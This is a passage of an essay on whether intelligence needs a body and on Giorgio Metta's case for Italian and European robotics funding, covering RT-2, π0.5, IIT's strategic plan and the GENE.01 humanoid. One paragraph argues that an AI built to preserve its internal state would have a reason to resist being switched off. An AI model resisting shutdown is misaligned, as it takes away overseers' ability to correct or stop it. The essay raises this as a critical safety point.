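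In their other, more open-ended test, they gave the models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. They sorted the answers into categories, such as bodily experience or mere word association, and compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers. No model scored above 0.37, while the human ceiling was about 0.97. The models offered more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

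The original volunteers for that experiment worked with German words and the models with English ones, but a second experiment gave nearly the same result, so translation probably isn't the main reason. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the bodily and emotional side of a concept when asked about it, but don't draw on it as people do. This is the best evidence here for the grounding claim, but it may partly reflect chatbots' training to give helpful, reference-style answers, which would lead them to define justice before mentioning an experience such as being angry at a referee.

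*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) sensibly argues that lacking a body doesn't prove a model has no access to meaning, since current models show "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", but that it does limit "human-like, experiential understanding". The second claim is hard to deny, since understanding from experience requires some experience. The more important question is whether lacking that experience makes a system worse at anything.

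### Hunger for machines

A team led from the University of Southern California says that intelligence does need a body. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) describes the paper they published in *Neuron* on 1 April 2026. The lead author, Akila Kadambi, argues that AI can't truly understand the world because it has no experience of it. Her main example is a cluster of moving dots placed on a walking person's body. People see the walker at once, but AI models have mistaken the dots for a constellation.

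Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in a preprint, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*. They distinguish external embodiment, in which a system perceives and acts on its surroundings, from internal embodiment, in which it keeps track of its own condition, as animals do with temperature, blood sugar and water. They think roboticists have worked on the external kind and AI researchers have neglected the internal one. They propose giving models internal variables to keep within limits and testing how well the models do so.

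The dots are weak support for this. Kadambi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 failed to see the figures and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though a small rotation could still confuse it. They expect more training and better designs to fix such problems. If they are right, the failure was in vision and doesn't show that a model needs something like hunger.

Their proposal also depends surprisingly little on a body. McNulty reports that they want to simulate what internal states do for us rather than copy human biology, and a programmer can build such a simulation on an ordinary computer. The proposal comes close to the biological definition of cognition that Metta and his co-authors adopted, but it wouldn't require a robot with skin.

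Kadambi also thinks such systems would be safer, because living things face consequences that restrain them, while today's AI has "no built-in costs". That may be true, but an AI that works to preserve its own internal state has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. Its safety would depend heavily on which states the designers chose for it to preserve.

### Robots that read first

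The physical-skill claim can be tested more directly, because engineers now use language models to control robots. A vision-language-action model starts as a model trained on huge numbers of web pages and captioned pictures. Engineers then collect demonstrations, usually by recording the camera images, the instruction and the motor commands while people steer a robot by remote control.

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) controls a robot arm by producing text. Its designers described each movement of the arm with eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one to signal that the task is over. They divided the range of each continuous number into 256 steps, so that an action became a short string of whole numbers. Training raises the probability of the string that matches the demonstrator's movement, just as it earlier raised the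 probability of the next word. When the robot runs, the model receives a camera image and an instruction and produces a string, the arm carries out the movement, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations that the robot data didn't cover, such as new objects and backgrounds, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked RT-2's training on web text and images. RT-2 was also far bigger, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, because a large model that the team trained from scratch on robot data did very badly. When someone asked for the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, though it couldn't have learned that dinosaurs are extinct by handling objects.

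The same researchers reported that the robot learned no new movements from the web data. It could apply its skills to unfamiliar things, but it had learned those skills from the demonstrations. This supports the central point of the physical-skill claim.

These success rates are old now. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, took a similar approach into real homes with *π0.5* (2025). Its mobile robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms missing from the training data. The company used about 400 hours of demonstrations from mobile robots, roughly the time a small child spends awake in five weeks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including the web and other kinds of robot. Performance in new homes rose as the company added homes to the training data, and with about 100 homes it came close to that of a model trained on data from the test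 homes.

Many of those other examples still came from robots handling things, so this doesn't show that text alone is enough. But it does weaken one of Metta and Fitzpatrick's arguments from the poking experiment, that a robot can't learn what its own motors do by watching others. A robot does need some data about its own motors, but it can apparently get by with a modest amount and use data from robots with different arms for much of the rest.

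Paolo and colleagues cite an older experiment that gives stronger evidence for the importance of action. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and controlled the movement, while the other rode along and saw the same things. Only the active kitten's vision developed normally. Metta and Fitzpatrick never compared their robot with a passive learner in this way, but they would have expected the same result. Unlike a kitten, though, a robot can download what other robots have learned.

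It also isn't clear that the interaction has to be physical. Paolo and colleagues, who want AI to learn by acting, expect much of the training to take place in simulators. Software can send motor commands to a simulated arm and learn from the results without touching anything. The simulation has to be accurate enough for the skill to carry over to a real arm, and that accuracy is harder to achieve for a wet sponge than for a wooden block.

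The demonstrations used to train RT-2 and π0.5 are not much like childhood either. Cog chose its own pokes and observed what happened, whereas these robots mostly imitate movements that a person chose. Their success is good evidence that physical skill needs data from physical action, but much weaker evidence on whether a robot has to gather those data by exploring for itself.

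## What research does Metta want Italy and Europe to fund?

Metta wants Italy to fund robots that help people with physical work, and he has proposed a state-funded foundation for AI research. At IIT he has made AI part of every research area. His reasons are mostly economic, and most of them would still hold if intelligence turned out not to need a body.

### What he told parliament

Metta was involved in AI policy well before ChatGPT. According to his biography for a 2026 economics festival, he was one of three Italian representatives at a G7 forum on AI in 2018 and helped write Italy's strategic agenda on AI. He made his fullest statement on policy in a November 2023 memorandum for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament.

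Metta wrote that an image classifier of 2012 had about 62 million parameters, while the models behind generative AI had hundreds of billions. Training these models took capital and energy as well as science. Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and few Italian groups could invest on that scale. Italy's economy depends on small and medium-sized firms, which he thought could benefit substantially from using AI.

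He also expected Italy to run short of workers. Using figures from ISTAT, the national statistics office, he wrote that by 2040 about 6.2 million young people would start work while 9.9 million workers reached retirement age, a shortfall of 3.7 million. He thought heavy automation could "undoubtedly" fill the gap. He had made the same argument in Bologna in 2016, without the figures. His claim is too confident, since the gap also depends on immigration, when people retire and how much work there is to do.

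Metta expected software and robots to develop differently. He correctly predicted that generative AI services for office work would soon be standard products that firms could customise. He thought robots that support workers had "enormous potential impact" because they could prevent injuries, help people with work-related illnesses and save the health service money. He didn't say what this implies for public spending, but one natural conclusion is that a government gains little by paying for another chatbot when firms can buy a good one.

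Metta wrote that AI would support people rather than replace them. But he also expected bots to handle routine customer enquiries, with people stepping in only when necessary, and collaborative robots to reduce both the effort a task takes and the number of workers it needs. A country short of millions of workers may welcome that, but a national shortage in 2040 does little for someone who loses a call-centre job in 2027, particularly if the vacancies are for welders.

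Metta warned that small firms might struggle to innovate while complying with the EU's data-protection law and its AI Act, which was then awaiting approval, but he didn't oppose either law. He proposed tax relief for developing AI and suggested lower taxes for small firms and start-ups in areas with AI research centres. He also wrote that medical staff must always remain responsible for a patient's care.

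His most specific proposal was to create new research bodies on what he called the "IIT model", a state-funded private-law foundation. He thought they could concentrate the AI expertise Italy needed to compete, and he wanted salaries that could rival those at the big technology companies. IIT has since advertised for founding laboratory heads at a separate Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry, but there is no evidence that his memorandum led to it.

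### A billion euros, with AI first

In the interview IIT published before ChatGPT appeared, Metta said the institute's next strategic plan would make computation and AI the "cornerstone" of all its research. IIT launched that plan in March 2024. ANSA's *IIT announces 1bn plan for frontier research into robots, AI* (2024) put research spending at €750 million over six years. A third was for basic research and the rest for five large programmes covering sustainability, health, RNA, the brain and machines, and "teaching science to computers".

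IIT's *Piano Strategico 2024-2029* allocates more than €150 million to AI and digital technology. IIT calls its approach "AI first", which means storing experimental data in forms that software can use, using AI in designing experiments, and automating laboratories. The plan includes a robotic chemistry laboratory much like the one Metta imagined in his essay for AB Review.

IIT concedes in the plan that it is difficult to compete with large companies in designing large language models. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI by 2023 was about eighty times IIT's six-year budget for AI and digital technology. IIT instead wants to develop methods that learn from less data. One way is to build in what engineers already know about the physical system, such as how a robot's arm is put together, so that the software doesn't have to learn it from examples. IIT plans to use open-source language models that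 others have made.

IIT lists humanoid robots and embodied AI among its strengths, but it lists the "increasingly tenuous" connection between embodied AI and the study of the mind and brain as a weakness. Making that connection was iCub's original purpose. The brain-and-machines programme is supposed to repair the connection by modelling how brains produce actions and putting the models into robots. IIT wanted potential users to be testing partly autonomous robots by 2026, the third year of the plan, and it wants robots that adapt and work on their own by 2029.

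### From the laboratory to the shipyard

IIT's main robot project for the workplace is ergoCub, which it runs with INAIL, the public insurer for workplace accidents. In his memorandum, Metta says the goal is to develop new humanoids and wearable devices that assess and reduce the risks to workers' physical and mental health. Sensors estimate how risky a task is, and AI uses the estimate to decide when the robot should intervene. The two institutions are also developing exoskeletons, robotic supports that workers wear, for jobs that machines can't take over.

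Generative Bionics, an IIT spin-off led by Daniele Pucci, is trying to turn this kind of research into a product. It raised €70 million in December 2025, and its backers include the venture-capital arm of Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), Italy's state-controlled investment bank. A month later Pucci presented its humanoid platform, GENE.01, at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas as a guest of the American chipmaker AMD, according to Wired Italia's *Io, e i robot*. In July 2026 the company announced a working robot that it said it had built in six months, and released its model of the robot for other developers. Like iCub, GENE.01 has a skin, which detects touch, nearby objects, force and temperature, according to *Tutti i record di GENE.01* (Lopes, 2026).

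The first customer is likely to be a shipyard. In February 2026 the shipbuilder Fincantieri (2026) announced a four-year project with the company to develop a humanoid that welds alongside people at its Sestri Ponente yard in Genoa. Fincantieri cited a shortage of skilled labour and European "technological sovereignty" as reasons, and expected the first tests by the end of 2026. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), published in December, puts the tests in the first quarter of 2027, with pre-series production and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030. A delay of a few months is normal for a new robot, but no one has yet shown that GENE.01 can do the job in a working shipyard.

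Making humanoids safe may be harder than getting them to weld. Cutting the power stops an ordinary factory robot, but a humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so it could fall on someone if its power were cut. International safety standards for humanoids are still being developed. Fiertler (2026) thinks the main challenge is getting the new humanoids safely into real industrial use.

### The race he fears losing

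"What worries me is losing the technological race," Metta told Sky TG24 in June 2026. The interview's introduction connects the remark with Europe's need for investment. Metta doesn't specify in the quotation whether he meant robots, language models or both, and he isn't known to have said how much Europe should spend.

Others have been more specific. Pulcini's *Robot europei in mostra al PE* (2026) reports that roboticists who showed their machines at the European Parliament asked for an EU strategy to create five to ten large robotics companies. Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, visited Generative Bionics on 1 October and said that Italy had lost the contest in generative AI but could win in robotics. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Innovazione*, he promised a support package for the industry and a joint policy paper with France and Germany. Metta was there, but that doesn't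 mean he shares Urso's view. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that in August Urso had also spoken of avoiding an invasion of Chinese humanoids.

Metta has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the interview with IIT, he named climate change, disease and the gap between rich and poor as serious global emergencies. He did not list AI, but he was giving examples, and this was before ChatGPT, so the omission isn't evidence that he thinks AI is safe. His worry about the race doesn't settle the matter either, since he could want Europe to keep up and still fear where the technology is going.

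### Two separate cases for robots

The case for funding robotics is both scientific and economic. The scientific case is that intelligence needs a body, so anyone who wants to understand or build it has to work with robots. The economic case is that Italy can't match American and Chinese spending on large models, but has strong manufacturing and too few workers. Metta's memorandum includes the main parts of the economic case but no argument that intelligence needs a body.

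The economic case can succeed even if the scientific one fails. If a program could be fully intelligent without a body, Fincantieri would still be short of welders, and the program couldn't weld. Cheap intelligence of this kind might even make robots more valuable, because its plans would still need to be carried out physically. The scientific case doesn't show that Italy should pay for the research, because even if intelligence does need a body, a laboratory in Shenzhen could build it.

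The two cases also favour different robots. If the aim is to understand how intelligence develops, the robot should explore like a child and learn from its mistakes. But a robot welding the hull of a cruise ship shouldn't experiment on the job. The economic case doesn't require a humanoid either, if an arm on wheels can do the work for less. So a government that accepts only the economic case could reasonably fund GENE.01 or a cheaper machine instead of the next iCub.

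The evidence for the economic case is mixed. Italy is Europe's second-largest market for industrial robots, after Germany, according to Bruno Siciliano's article in *Benvenuti nell'era degli umanoidi* (Siciliano, Hope and colleagues, 2026), a magazine feature to which Metta also contributed. This shows that Italy buys many robots, not that it makes them, though buying and making may support each other. Carriero, Romano and colleagues (2026) write in *La robotica come leva strategica per l'Europa e il ruolo chiave dell'Italia*, a CDP briefing, that Europe and Japan hold the part of the robotics supply chain that adds the most value.

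But the argument that Italy can't match foreign spending applies to robots too. Firms around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China and about 16% in all of Europe. 9colonne's *Italy's robotics industry bets big on AI-powered machines* cites Polytechnic University of Milan figures on 493 robotics companies founded since 2020, most of them in North America and Asia. Ten Italian start-ups had raised just over $120 million in total. If that includes Generative Bionics, that company alone raised well over half of it. IIT lists Tesla, Toyota, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind as competitive threats.

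Humanoids also won't soon fill the workforce gap that Metta predicts. Affari & Finanza (2026) gives an estimate of 250,000 to 500,000 humanoids worldwide by 2030, with 40,000 to 80,000 in EU manufacturing. Even if all 80,000 went to Italy and each replaced one worker, they would cover about 2% of the shortfall he expects by 2040. Other kinds of automation, including the office software he thought would develop on its own, would have to cover far more of it.

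### Italian bodies, foreign models

Robots increasingly run on large models that other countries make, so funding robotics may not end Italy's dependence on foreign models. Engineers usually build vision-language-action models on general-purpose ones, and the strongest of those come from American and Chinese companies. An August article in L'Espresso (2026) similarly warns that Italy could end up selling components and buying back finished robots if the software, data and capital belong to others. It proposes copying Airbus, the European aircraft maker, by pooling demand, capital, research, standards and production across the continent.

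Metta and IIT have a partial answer to this objection, though neither presented it as one. In the memorandum, Metta argued that relying on the open-source models that companies such as Meta and Salesforce were releasing would spread AI faster and cut costs for small firms. Downloading a model is safer than renting access, because a robot maker can keep using it even if the developer stops publishing new ones. But the robot maker would then fall behind competitors with newer models, so Italy would still depend on a foreign company's willingness to keep releasing new models for free.

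How much this matters depends on what turns out to be scarce. If the general model provides most of a robot's ability and the robot needs little data of its own, as π0.5 suggests, a small Italian company can build a good robot cheaply, but so can everyone else, and most of the profit may go to whoever makes the model. Italy's position would be better if data from touch and from difficult trades such as ship welding proved essential, because the internet has little of either. GENE.01's skin is partly a bet that touch data will be essential. Even then, Italy would benefit only if Italian firms kept control of the data.

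Metta also has an interest in the outcome, because he directs an institute that gains from spending on robots. The most prominent Italian humanoid company came out of that institute. In the memorandum he cites INAIL's investments as evidence of what robots could do for workers, but INAIL made them in partnership with IIT. CDP, whose economists wrote the hopeful briefing on robotics, has invested in Generative Bionics through its venture arm. Much of the encouraging evidence therefore comes from people who would benefit if others believed it, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

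Neither Metta nor IIT is known to have replied to this criticism. IIT's budget plan does count against the idea that he simply favours his own field, because it gives computational science an extra 4% of the total budget and takes the money from other research areas, including robotics. But the money stays within IIT, so the plan doesn't show whether the government should give IIT more. A better test would be whether Fincantieri, after trying GENE.01 in its yard, wants to buy more of the robots at a price that covers their cost.
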